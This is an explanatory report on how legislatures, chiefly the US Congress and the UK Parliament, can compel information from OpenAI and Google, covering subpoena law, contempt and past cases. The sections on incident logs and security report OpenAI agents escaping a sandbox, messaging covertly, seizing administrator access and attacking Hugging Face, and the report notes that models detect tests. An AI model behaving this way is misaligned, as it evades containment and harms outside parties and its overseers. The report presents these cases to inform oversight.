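# How national legislatures scrutinise commercial AI development at OpenAI and Google

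## The two companies and what a legislature might need to know about them

National legislatures scrutinise commercial AI development mainly by questioning the companies that do it. Their committees hold hearings, write letters, demand documents and publish reports. The companies of most interest are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which builds its Gemini models through its research unit Google DeepMind. Most of what a legislator would want to know about such a model is held by the company that built it, so scrutiny depends on how much of that information the legislature can obtain and how it can use it. This is a current issue in the United States, where the Democratic Party takes over both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and gains the power to issue subpoenas (binding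 orders to testify or hand over documents).

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It took its present form on 28 October 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, must pursue a stated mission and weigh the interests of people besides its shareholders. At that point the Foundation held 26 per cent of the Group, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation controls the Group because it alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the whole organisation.

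The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed this restructuring in return for concessions, of which Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaign groups critical of OpenAI, counts 20. Directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The Group must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its leaders must meet the attorneys general's staff regularly. The two officials have no comparable power over Google, which was never a charity. But the arrangement informs them much more than anyone else, because nothing about the content of those meetings is public and the first yearly report had not appeared by September 2026.

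OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The company confidentially filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, when it had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. He cited safety and spoke of an "ill-advised moment to go public" (interview summarised in Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By 1 December the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, and OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026) from private investors, who presumably see accounts that legislators do not.

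Google DeepMind started as an independent London company in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain team in 2023. It is still based in London, but its owner is Alphabet, Google's Californian parent, whose shares trade on the Nasdaq. Alphabet therefore publishes audited accounts every year and results every quarter, along with a discussion of the risks it faces. Readers learn little about frontier models from these documents. Since 2023 Alphabet has included the cost of developing its general AI models in a category of shared group costs, together with unrelated items, and it does not report spending on safety work separately. If OpenAI listed its shares, it would have to disclose its revenue, losses and major lawsuits, but probably not how many people check its models for dangerous abilities.

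Location also affects which legislatures can scrutinise the companies. Both parent companies are American, so Congress has authority over them. Google DeepMind's leaders and many of its researchers work in Britain, which gives the UK Parliament some authority over them that it lacks over executives in San Francisco.

### How a frontier model is made, tested and released

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections, known as weights, when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model,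 for instance by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not, and alternate between training and testing until it meets their specification. Engineers then combine it with other software, such as content filters, web access and a chat window, to make a product. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system built around several models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

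Developers often use a new model inside the company (internal deployment) before offering it to customers (external deployment). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, calls for confinement in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse during external deployment. Internal deployment is difficult for a legislature to scrutinise, because a capable model can be doing useful work or causing damage while nobody outside the company knows it exists.

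Testing goes on throughout, but good results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

Developers publish two kinds of safety document. One is the safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards are enough.

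Google DeepMind assesses risk against "critical capability levels", using a process explained in Google DeepMind (2025). In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains, which trigger assessment and mitigation earlier, according to the summary in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that both companies' frameworks, and those of six other developers, contained conditions for halting development.

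A system card, which Google calls a model card, is published by the developer to report a particular model's tests and known risks. It includes only part of the developer's larger internal file. At OpenAI, staff write reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group reviews them, and the company's leadership decides on release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release. That promise does not require a card for a model the company never releases.

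### What outsiders cannot see

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. They have trade secrets to protect, and a full account of a security flaw would help future attackers. Still, a legislature might well need six kinds of fact that it cannot establish without help from the company or someone inside it.

1. What unreleased models can do. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical level on 1 September: given suitable tools and access, the model could discover security holes that nobody had known about and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, with no human directing it along the way. OpenAI chose to publish this. Had it kept quiet, outsiders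 would have had no obvious way to find out.

2. Raw test results. A system card gives scores and conclusions. To check them, an expert would want the test questions, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the transcripts. The framework does not fill the gap, since, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by an outside reader, pointed out, it does not discuss the details of the capability tests.

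3. Incident logs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the earlier history from OpenAI's later disclosures. The agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July the tests resumed. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. For nine weeks, then, the warning signs were visible only inside OpenAI, and even there staff did not at first understand them.

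4. Security. This covers how well a company guards its internal systems and its models' weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Google DeepMind's framework now sets a higher standard against misuse, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. That is a target, and whether the company meets it is a separate fact. OpenAI's agents, during the same episode, gained administrator access to some of the company's own systems and read hundreds of stored credentials.

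5. Decisions to release. A legislator might ask who approved a model, on what evidence and over whose objections. The public knows that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has twice formally requested a delay because its chair, Zico Kolter, testified to it in May 2026 in the lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against the company. The details of when and why are still missing.

6. Money, staff and computing power spent on safety. Published figures are rare. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the cost of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent in computing overhead, which is informative about one measure and leaves the total unknown. Even the existence of a team can be in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained, as Constantin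 (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounted. A committee with the staff list could probably settle the matter in an afternoon.

These facts came out because a company volunteered them, a victim went public, a witness testified under oath in a private lawsuit or a newspaper had sources. None came out in answer to a legislature. A few prominent cases cannot show that legislatures never learn such things, but they suggest judging any instrument a legislature uses by whether it could uncover facts like these.

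### Inquiry, regulation and what lies between

Legislative inquiry is fact-finding by a legislature or its committees, through letters, hearings, document demands and reports. It can expose problems and recommend changes, but it cannot order a company to change a product. Formal regulation consists of binding legal duties applied by a public authority that can investigate, issue orders and impose penalties. Discussions of AI policy often conflate both with companies' voluntary promises and with pressure from politicians and officials that has no legal force.

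| | Who acts | What it can require | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative inquiry | A legislature or its committees | Answers, witnesses and documents, sometimes by binding order | Bad publicity; after a binding order, possibly proceedings for contempt |
| Formal regulation | A public authority acting under a law | Information and changes in conduct | Orders, fines or court action |
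| Voluntary commitment | The company | Nothing beyond what the company chooses | Damage to its reputation |
| Informal government pressure | A minister, an official or a single legislator | Nothing; it is a request | No legal penalty, though perhaps lost contracts or harsher laws later |

Voluntary commitments are weak because the company that makes them can change them without anyone's permission. OpenAI once committed not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company changed its framework so that it could consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

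OpenAI has since put its legal duties and its voluntary promises in separate documents. In May OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its wider practices, including those that go beyond the law. Failure to comply with the newer document can bring penalties under the Californian statute. Not For Private Gain argues that this document is also weaker, because it largely covers externally deployed models and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older framework provides for third-party testing. OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach. That may be so, but legislators have reason to ask executives who cite "our framework" which document they mean.

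OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general are closer to regulation than to promises. Unlike most regulation, they came out of negotiation and bind a single company. But public authorities with legal powers over charities back them, and OpenAI cannot drop them at will.

A harder test is a senator's letter after which a company withdraws a product, as happened with Google's Gemma model in 2025. A single senator's letter creates no duty to withdraw anything, so although the result looks like regulation, the law would have done nothing had the company refused. The company may also bring the product back when it likes, and its competitors may go on selling theirs. Any questions in the letter are part of legislative inquiry and should be judged by the answers they get, while any demand for withdrawal is informal pressure. The letter can succeed completely as pressure and fail as inquiry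 if the company withdraws the product but discloses none of the six kinds of fact above. The company may also have had its own reasons to act, which the order of events alone cannot rule out.

Legislatures hold inquiries for three purposes, which require different evidence. The first is to prepare laws. Lawmakers who act early may adopt rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting leaves people unprotected in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Learning early about unreleased capabilities and about incidents would make the choice less difficult. The second purpose is to oversee the government, which buys AI models, tests them and negotiates with their makers. If a company is unhelpful, a committee can ask a government department what the company told it. The third purpose is to inform the public. Even a hearing that yields no new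 facts may have some value if it puts a company executive's answer on the record for later comparison.

Confidential documents can serve the first two purposes but are of little use for the third, so a committee that accepts secrecy in exchange for access limits what it can use them for. In the United States, the purpose of an inquiry also matters legally, because Congress's power to compel evidence comes from its power to legislate.

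## What the US Congress can compel

The US Constitution does not mention a power to investigate. The Supreme Court has inferred one from Congress's power to make laws, so a committee may compel evidence only to support lawmaking. Committees usually meet that condition easily. A company that wants to resist benefits more from the enforcement process, which is slow and depends mostly on people outside Congress.

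### Legislative purpose

The leading case is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee was investigating why the attorney general had not prosecuted people involved in the Teapot Dome scandal, a bribery affair over government oil leases. It ordered his brother, a private citizen, to testify, but the brother refused. A lower court sided with the brother because it thought the senators were really putting the attorney general on trial, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the power of inquiry, "with process to enforce it", is essential to legislating, and that courts should presume a legislative aim when Congress could pass a law on the subject. Later courts have mostly stayed deferential, according to the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's handbook for committees. A committee need not announce a bill in advance, and its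 members' hostile motives do not invalidate an otherwise proper inquiry.

In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a witness's conviction for contempt and held that Congress has no general authority to expose people's private affairs. If a witness objects that a question is irrelevant, the committee must explain what it is investigating and how the question bears on it. A committee also may not use a subpoena to try someone for a crime. These limits give a frontier developer little protection from questions about model testing, security or incident reporting, since Congress could plainly legislate on those subjects. A demand for executives' private correspondence on unrelated matters would be easier to challenge.

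In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) the Court was stricter. Three House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's personal financial records from his banks and his accounting firm. The Court told judges in such cases to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than reasonably necessary, how good the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and what burden the subpoena placed on the president.

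The test probably does not protect companies in general, even though the firms that received those subpoenas were private. The Court was worried about a contest between two branches of government, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the four considerations appear tailored to presidential records. Courts would therefore apply the older, more lenient standard to a subpoena for OpenAI's or Google's own files. *Mazars* could still matter if a committee asked either company for the president's personal records, for instance while investigating corporate ties to the White House.

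A committee must also stay within the subject its chamber has assigned to it and follow its own rules, and a company's lawyers will look for failures to do either. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a committee authorised to investigate lobbying had demanded information from an organisation that published political books. The Court read "lobbying" narrowly and ruled that the committee could not enforce its demand. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), a witness escaped conviction because the committee had not properly considered his request for a private hearing, as its rules required.

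### From a letter to a deposition

Most of what Congress learns from companies comes from requests that they are not legally required to answer. Committees compel companies to provide information when requests fail, or when a chair expects them to fail.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from individual members | Any member of either party | No legal penalty; perhaps bad publicity |
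| Committee letter | Usually the chair | No direct penalty; the chair may seek a subpoena |
| Preservation request | Any member or committee | No penalty for declining; destroying records to obstruct a committee's inquiry is a crime |
| Voluntary briefing | Members or their staff, by invitation | No legal penalty; a committee may escalate |
| Transcribed interview | A committee, by agreement with the witness | Possibly a subpoena to testify |
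| Hearing | A committee | No penalty for declining an invitation; a witness under subpoena risks contempt |
| Subpoena | A committee or subcommittee, often through its chair | Contempt proceedings or a civil suit |
| Deposition | A committee with specific authority to take one | The same, if the committee has issued a subpoena |

Members of the minority party can send letters, ask for briefings and question witnesses at the majority's hearings. In the House they can also insist on calling some witnesses. But they cannot compel anyone to appear or produce a document. The law firm Marten Law warns clients in *Navigating the Oversight Investigations to Come* that letters from individual members are common but unenforceable without a committee's authority. The same limits apply to members of the majority unless they are acting for a committee.

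A preservation request asks a company to keep records that it might otherwise delete. It can be useful well before a subpoena, because companies routinely delete old messages and system logs. A company that deletes records after receiving a specific request will also find it harder to explain the deletion as routine. To prove obstruction, however, a prosecutor would have to show an improper purpose.

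A transcribed interview is a private question-and-answer session, typically with committee staff. A hearing is public unless the committee votes to close it. Many committees let the chair decide whether to put witnesses under oath. A witness may bring a lawyer, but has no right to present evidence or cross-examine anyone.

Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the senior minority member. Most Senate chairs need either the consent of their committee's senior minority member or a committee vote, which a united majority can win. The exceptions are the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who can act alone.

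House rules provide for subpoenas to any person or entity "within the United States", which makes Google DeepMind's executives in London harder to subpoena. The rules do cover Alphabet, which would struggle to argue that it does not control its subsidiary's files.

A deposition is sworn questioning in private. It suits technical subjects because committee lawyers can spend hours on details that would be missed in a hearing. In the House, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), majority and minority lawyers get equal time, in rounds of up to 60 minutes a side. The chair rules on objections, and only a committee member can appeal a ruling. The House gave nearly all its standing committees the power to take depositions for 2025 and 2026, and the new majority will have to renew it. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee and the Permanent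 Subcommittee on Investigations are among the few panels with this power.

### Privileges and trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give a congressional committee self-incriminating testimony, but a corporation has no such right. An engineer might therefore decline to describe an incident, while the company would still have to hand over its records of it. The committee could ask a court to order the engineer to testify in return for immunity, which would stop prosecutors from using the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the engineer. The request needs approval from a majority of the full chamber or two-thirds of the committee.

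Because the First Amendment protects speech, courts must weigh Congress's need for information against the witness's interests. The Supreme Court has never struck down a congressional subpoena on First Amendment grounds, but the amendment can still influence legislators. In 1971 the president of the broadcaster CBS refused to give a House subcommittee unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon. The full committee voted 25 to 13 for contempt, but the House declined to hold him in contempt. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonably broad demands, although in *McPhaul v. United States* (1960) the Court accepted a subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" on a specified subject.

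Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, is weaker before Congress than in court. The privilege comes from judge-made common law. Both chambers have long maintained that common law cannot limit a constitutional power, and that each committee may therefore decide whether to honour the privilege. The Congressional Research Service describes this position with some sympathy. However, the Supreme Court remarked in *Mazars* that recipients of subpoenas "have long been understood" to retain common-law privileges, and some lawyers think this suggests the justices would side with companies. The remark was not part of the ruling, and the question remains open.

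Trade secrecy is an even weaker ground for withholding information from Congress. The federal Trade Secrets Act punishes government officials who disclose business secrets without authority, but it does not excuse a company from answering Congress. Nothing in the Act's legislative history suggests that it was meant to apply to members of Congress or their staff. Courts have also held that giving a document to a committee does not count as making it public.

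Committees usually compromise. They may accept redactions or find another way to see the material, and they give substantial weight to sound claims of privilege. A committee can also issue a "friendly subpoena", which the company welcomes because it provides legal cover for disclosure. A developer might want one if its contracts with customers or outside testers require confidentiality. But Das and Favre concede in *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* that no method guarantees protection, because committees control the records they receive and can publish them.

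### Three ways to enforce a subpoena

A company that receives a congressional subpoena generally cannot ask a judge to cancel it, as it could with an ordinary subpoena. PLI Chronicle's *Congress's Sweeping Power to Conduct Investigations* (2023) explains that, to challenge the subpoena, the company must refuse to comply, wait for Congress to act against it and only then raise its objections in court. Courts are more willing to step in early when a committee demands the company's records from somebody else. If a committee subpoenaed OpenAI's auditor for OpenAI's papers, OpenAI could try suing the auditor to stop it from complying, much as Trump sued his accountants and banks.

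The oldest means of enforcement is inherent contempt. The House or Senate has its Sergeant at Arms arrest the witness, holds a hearing, and can detain the witness until he or she cooperates or that Congress ends. Neither chamber needs the other branches to do this, but neither appears to have used the power since the 1930s. The threat alone helped Senator Sam Ervin obtain testimony from President Nixon's aides during Watergate. The House seems unlikely, though, to detain OpenAI's Sam Altman for withholding server logs.

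Criminal contempt has been available since 1857. If the full House or Senate votes for it, the chamber's presiding officer refers the case to a federal prosecutor. A conviction can bring a fine and up to a year in prison, but Congress may still not get the documents. The Justice Department claims discretion over whether to prosecute. Its best-known refusals have involved government officials, so they are imperfect evidence of how it would treat a company. Until January 2029, a Democratic committee would have to rely on President Trump's Justice Department to prosecute.

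A civil suit is the route most likely to produce documents. A judge can order the witness to comply, and a witness who still refuses can be held in contempt of court. A federal statute clearly allows the Senate to sue private parties in the District of Columbia. But the Senate must first pass a resolution, and a minority can block most votes unless a supermajority ends debate, so Democrats would probably need some Republican support.

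The House can authorise a suit by simple majority, or through a leadership group that acts for it in litigation, but unlike the Senate it has no statute providing for suits to enforce its subpoenas. When the House sued the former White House counsel Donald McGahn for his testimony, the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2020 that the House had standing, meaning a sufficient stake to bring the case. A three-judge panel then dismissed the suit because no law gave the House a right to sue. The parties settled in 2021 while the full court was reviewing that decision, and McGahn gave a private interview. The court then set aside the panel's ruling, so a company could still argue that the House has no right to sue.

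### False statements

Perjury requires an oath, but lying to Congress can be a crime without one. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes knowing and wilful falsehoods on matters of substance with up to five years in prison. It covers statements in hearings and depositions and, as the Congressional Research Service interprets it, in interviews with committee staff.

The offence probably does not cover a reply to a letter from minority members. Apart from administrative filings, it covers only inquiries authorised by a committee, subcommittee, commission or "office of the Congress", according to the Justice Department's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*. Members writing on their own normally lack that authority. A Supreme Court decision in 1995 had cast doubt on whether the offence applied to statements made to Congress at all, and Congress restored that coverage the next year.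 The House Judiciary Committee's *Government Accountability Act of 1996* (1996), a report on an earlier version of the bill, explains that legislators wanted to leave out ordinary correspondence because fear of prosecution might discourage people from giving Congress information.

The word "office" leaves some room for argument. Covington's *D.C. Circuit Rules Obstruction of Office of Congressional Ethics Not a Crime* (2020) describes an appeals court decision upholding a congressional aide's convictions for false statements to the Office of Congressional Ethics, which is not a committee. The court also held that the separate crime of obstructing Congress covers only inquiries by a chamber or its committees. A prosecutor might try to extend its reasoning on false statements to a senator's personal office, but the phrase "office of the Congress" fits an official ethics body much more naturally.

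This gap matters less once the members who wrote the letters become committee chairs. If a company gave a misleading answer to a letter from minority members in 2026 and knowingly repeats it to a committee's investigation in 2027, the second answer can be a crime. Here too, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, but it generally has five years to do so, which extends beyond the current president's term.

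### How long Backpage held out

The Senate's dispute with Backpage, a classified-advertising website, is the best guide to what happens when a technology company refuses a congressional request. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that sex traffickers were using the site's "adult" section, and in April 2015 it asked how the company screened advertisements. In *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, Judge Tatel (2017) recounted what followed. Backpage sent its general counsel for an interview, then ignored follow-up questions. The subcommittee issued a subpoena on 7 July. Backpage objected that it was too broad and violated the First Amendment, so the subcommittee withdrew it and on 1 October sent a new one to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer. He supplied a few documents and refused to search for more.

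The subcommittee took a proposal to sue to its parent committee on 29 February 2016 (Bean, 2020, *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2016 District Court Opinion Upholding Subpoena*). The Senate approved the suit in March by 96 votes to 0 (Midpage, *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*). On 5 August a district judge ordered Ferrer to comply within ten days. Ferrer asked three courts in turn to suspend the order. He produced about 110,000 pages on 13 September, the day the Supreme Court turned him down. In late November he handed over the rest of the material that he admitted was not privileged.

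Backpage held back most of its documents for more than 14 months after the first subpoena, even though not one senator voted in its favour. It never handed over the documents for which it claimed attorney-client privilege. The subcommittee held its last hearing and published its report on 10 January 2017, then told the appeals court that it no longer wanted the withheld documents. On 16 May the court declared the case moot and cancelled the lower court's orders. Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege, Congressional Investigations* (2017) noted that this wiped out a rare ruling that might have made the privilege harder to assert before Congress.

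Backpage also permanently lost control of its documents. Ferrer wanted the court to make the subcommittee return or destroy them, or at least stop publishing them. Tatel replied that the separation of powers forbade such an order when a committee was using documents for legitimate legislative work. He added that a witness who wants an appeals court to rule on his objections has to keep defying the order and be held in contempt. Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016) observed that most companies cannot endure the bad publicity of contempt proceedings, so courts rarely rule on congressional subpoenas.

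### What changes on 3 January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. They were on track for at least 54 Senate seats and more than 250 in the House, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a law firm's briefing published two days after the election. Congress's legal powers will stay the same, but Democrats will be able to use subpoenas to follow up the hundreds of letters they sent to the administration and private parties in 2026. Subpoenas are likely early in the year, once committees have organised and adopted their rules. Democrats can already send preservation requests.

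The incoming chairs have promised to use these powers vigorously, but their best-known statements are not about AI. On election night Robert Garcia, due to chair the House Oversight Committee, said only "Lawyer up." Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, posted "Subpoenas." Jamie Raskin, in line to chair House Judiciary, has been working with party leaders to divide the investigations among committees.

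The law firm Morrison Foerster expects hearings with AI executives in both chambers, partly because comprehensive legislation is unlikely and partly because 57 per cent of voters in exit polls thought AI would do more harm than good. It lists the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee among the main ones to watch. The forecast is plausible, though the firm advises companies under investigation and so has some incentive to predict a busy year.

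In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) collected promises from lawmakers on 22 and 23 November. The only company they single out is the chipmaker Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded answers about compliance with export controls. While Republicans still held the majority, three House committees arranged a transcribed interview with Nvidia's chief executive for 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee scheduled a hearing for 3 December. An inquiry into chip exports may uncover little about how OpenAI or Google tests its models.

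### A subpoena for OpenAI's incident logs

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee subpoenas OpenAI's internal records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, from 12 May to 21 July 2026. The subpoena covers system logs, the responders' advice of 27 June and any record of the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

OpenAI might argue that the committee wants to punish it for an embarrassing accident. *McGrain* is a strong answer, since Congress could require developers to report such incidents and would legislate better if it knew how this one happened. The chair could strengthen the case by naming that possible law in the subpoena and checking that the subject falls within the committee's remit. An objection to the breadth of the request would also be weak, because the Court accepted a much vaguer demand in *McPhaul* and this one covers ten weeks and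 a single episode.

OpenAI could object under the First Amendment, as Backpage did, perhaps claiming that the logs reveal protected choices about what its models output. A court would weigh that claim against Congress's need for the logs, and the claim seems weak when the logs record a break-in. The Fifth Amendment would not help OpenAI, although individual employees might invoke it if the committee called them to testify.

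Security is a better reason for caution, because raw logs could reveal how the agents broke out and which weaknesses they used, and a leak might help someone repeat the attack. OpenAI would probably combine this argument with trade secrecy. Neither argument gives it a legal right to refuse, but a sensible committee would negotiate. Its staff could read the logs at OpenAI's offices, with working attack code removed, or the committee could receive them in closed session. House rules would then require a majority vote before release. The committee would need its own technical expert to judge whether the redactions had removed only what was dangerous.

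OpenAI would find it hard to claim attorney-client privilege over logs that are generated automatically or that engineers write as events unfold. It would have a much better claim to withhold a review that its lawyers commissioned afterwards. The committee could reject that claim, but it might then spend a year in court over one report. Backpage kept its privileged papers after such a dispute with a Senate subcommittee.

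If OpenAI refused to comply at all, the Justice Department might not prosecute, and a civil suit by the House would lack a clear statutory basis. At the pace of the second Backpage subpoena, the first large delivery of documents would arrive in mid-February 2028. The new Congress would still be sitting, but the documents would come too late to inform a law written in 2027. A dispute over the House's right to sue could add months. A Senate committee would have a stronger legal basis for a suit, if it could find the votes to bring one.

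OpenAI has its own reasons to settle sooner. It hopes to list its shares in the first half of 2027, and a contempt vote would be awkward to explain to investors. The committee could also subpoena Hugging Face for its records of the attack, and OpenAI would have little basis to block that subpoena. Those records would help establish what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June.

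## What parliaments outside the United States can compel

Parliaments in the British tradition can order witnesses to attend and bring papers, and unlike Congress they don't have to show a legislative purpose. But their orders are harder to enforce. The UK House of Commons has not fined anyone for contempt since 1666, and no parliament can enforce an order against a foreign executive who stays in the United States.

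### From invitation to admonishment in Britain

The House of Commons has delegated its power to "send for persons, papers and records" to its select committees, the groups of MPs that examine a government department or a subject and publish reports. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has a similar power to "require the submission of written evidence and documents" and examine witnesses, according to its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

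A Commons committee nearly always invites a witness first. If the witness declines, the committee can order them to attend at a set date and time. The chair signs the order and sends it by registered post, or an official from the office of the Serjeant at Arms, who keeps order in the Commons, delivers it by hand. *The Commons power to summon witnesses* (2011) quotes a Commons guide that describes this procedure. Committees can demand papers in the same way.

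Hannah White, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that a committee's power to compel witnesses covers people within the UK but not the Crown or members of either House. A committee could therefore order a Google DeepMind researcher in the UK to attend. It could request, but not compel, the government to share the results of the AI Security Institute's tests on the company's models. The institute (AISI) is a government body that examines models with their developers' cooperation.

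A committee cannot punish a witness who refuses to give evidence. It has to report the refusal to the House, which may treat it as contempt. *Will they come when you do call for them?* (Evans, 2021) recounts how Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, went through this whole process. He declined an invitation to give evidence to a committee investigating "fake news", then defied the committee's formal order and an order from the House itself, the first of its kind in nearly a century. In June 2018 the House referred him to the Committee of Privileges, which found him in contempt in March 2019. The House formally admonished him on 2 April. Less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief political adviser.

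The Commons used to imprison people for contempt as well as admonish them, but it last imprisoned a member of the public in 1880. If it tried again, MPs would be both accusers and judges, which would probably violate the right to a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Malta on similar grounds in *Demicoli v. Malta* (1991), after its parliament had tried a magazine editor for insulting members. Evans reports that the Committee of Privileges also thought that simply reasserting these long-unused powers might look like an empty gesture.

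Witnesses rarely refuse to comply, according to Evans, and executives of a large company have more to lose from a finding of contempt than Cummings did. But a company willing to accept the embarrassment would face few other consequences.

### The criminal offence that Parliament did not create

In May 2021 the Committee of Privileges proposed letting the courts punish people who ignore a select committee's summons. Its draft bill applied to "an individual" who ignored a summons and had no good reason for doing so, according to the text printed by The Critic, a political magazine. A company could not have committed this offence, so a committee would have had to name a responsible person at the company.

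The main constitutional objection was that a judge trying a reluctant witness might have to consider whether the summons was proper, while Article 9 of the late seventeenth-century Bill of Rights forbids courts to question proceedings in Parliament. The committee admitted that the offence would encroach on Article 9 but saw no other way to make the power effective. Under its revised draft of June 2022, the Speaker of the House would issue the summons instead of a committee. A court could then have imposed a fine or up to six months in prison, according to UK Parliament's *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation*.

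The government replied in October 2022, and the inquiry closed on 30 May 2024, according to the timeline in UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts*. Parliament dissolved that day for a general election without passing the bill. The offence would have given committees a credible threat against executives in Britain, but little power over those who stay abroad, who have caused committees at least as much trouble.

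### Facebook in 2018

The committee that pursued Cummings also wanted to question Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about the misuse of users' data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Zuckerberg declined, and in April 2018 Facebook sent its chief technology officer instead. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, warned it would issue a formal summons the next time Zuckerberg entered the country. In November legislators from nine countries met in London and questioned a Facebook policy executive, who sat beside an empty chair left for Zuckerberg.

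The following year, Canada's parliament also failed to get Zuckerberg to appear. Skok (2019) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg criticized for ignoring committee invitation* that the Commons ethics committee voted to summon him and his chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, the next time either entered Canada. Two of the company's policy officials attended in their place.

Collins had much more success with Ted Kramer, an American whose small software company, Six4Three, was suing Facebook in California. Kramer had copies of internal Facebook documents that the court had sealed. When he visited London on business in November 2018, the committee had an order delivered to his hotel. After he missed the deadline, parliamentary officials escorted him to Westminster and warned him that he risked a fine or imprisonment, and he handed over the documents.

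On 5 December the committee published about 250 pages of documents. They showed that Facebook had let certain companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, keep special access to data after it restricted other developers, and that Zuckerberg had personally approved cutting off access for Vine, a rival video app. Facebook said that Six4Three had selected the documents to mislead. Even so, they included written records of Zuckerberg's own decisions, which questioning him at a hearing might never have revealed.

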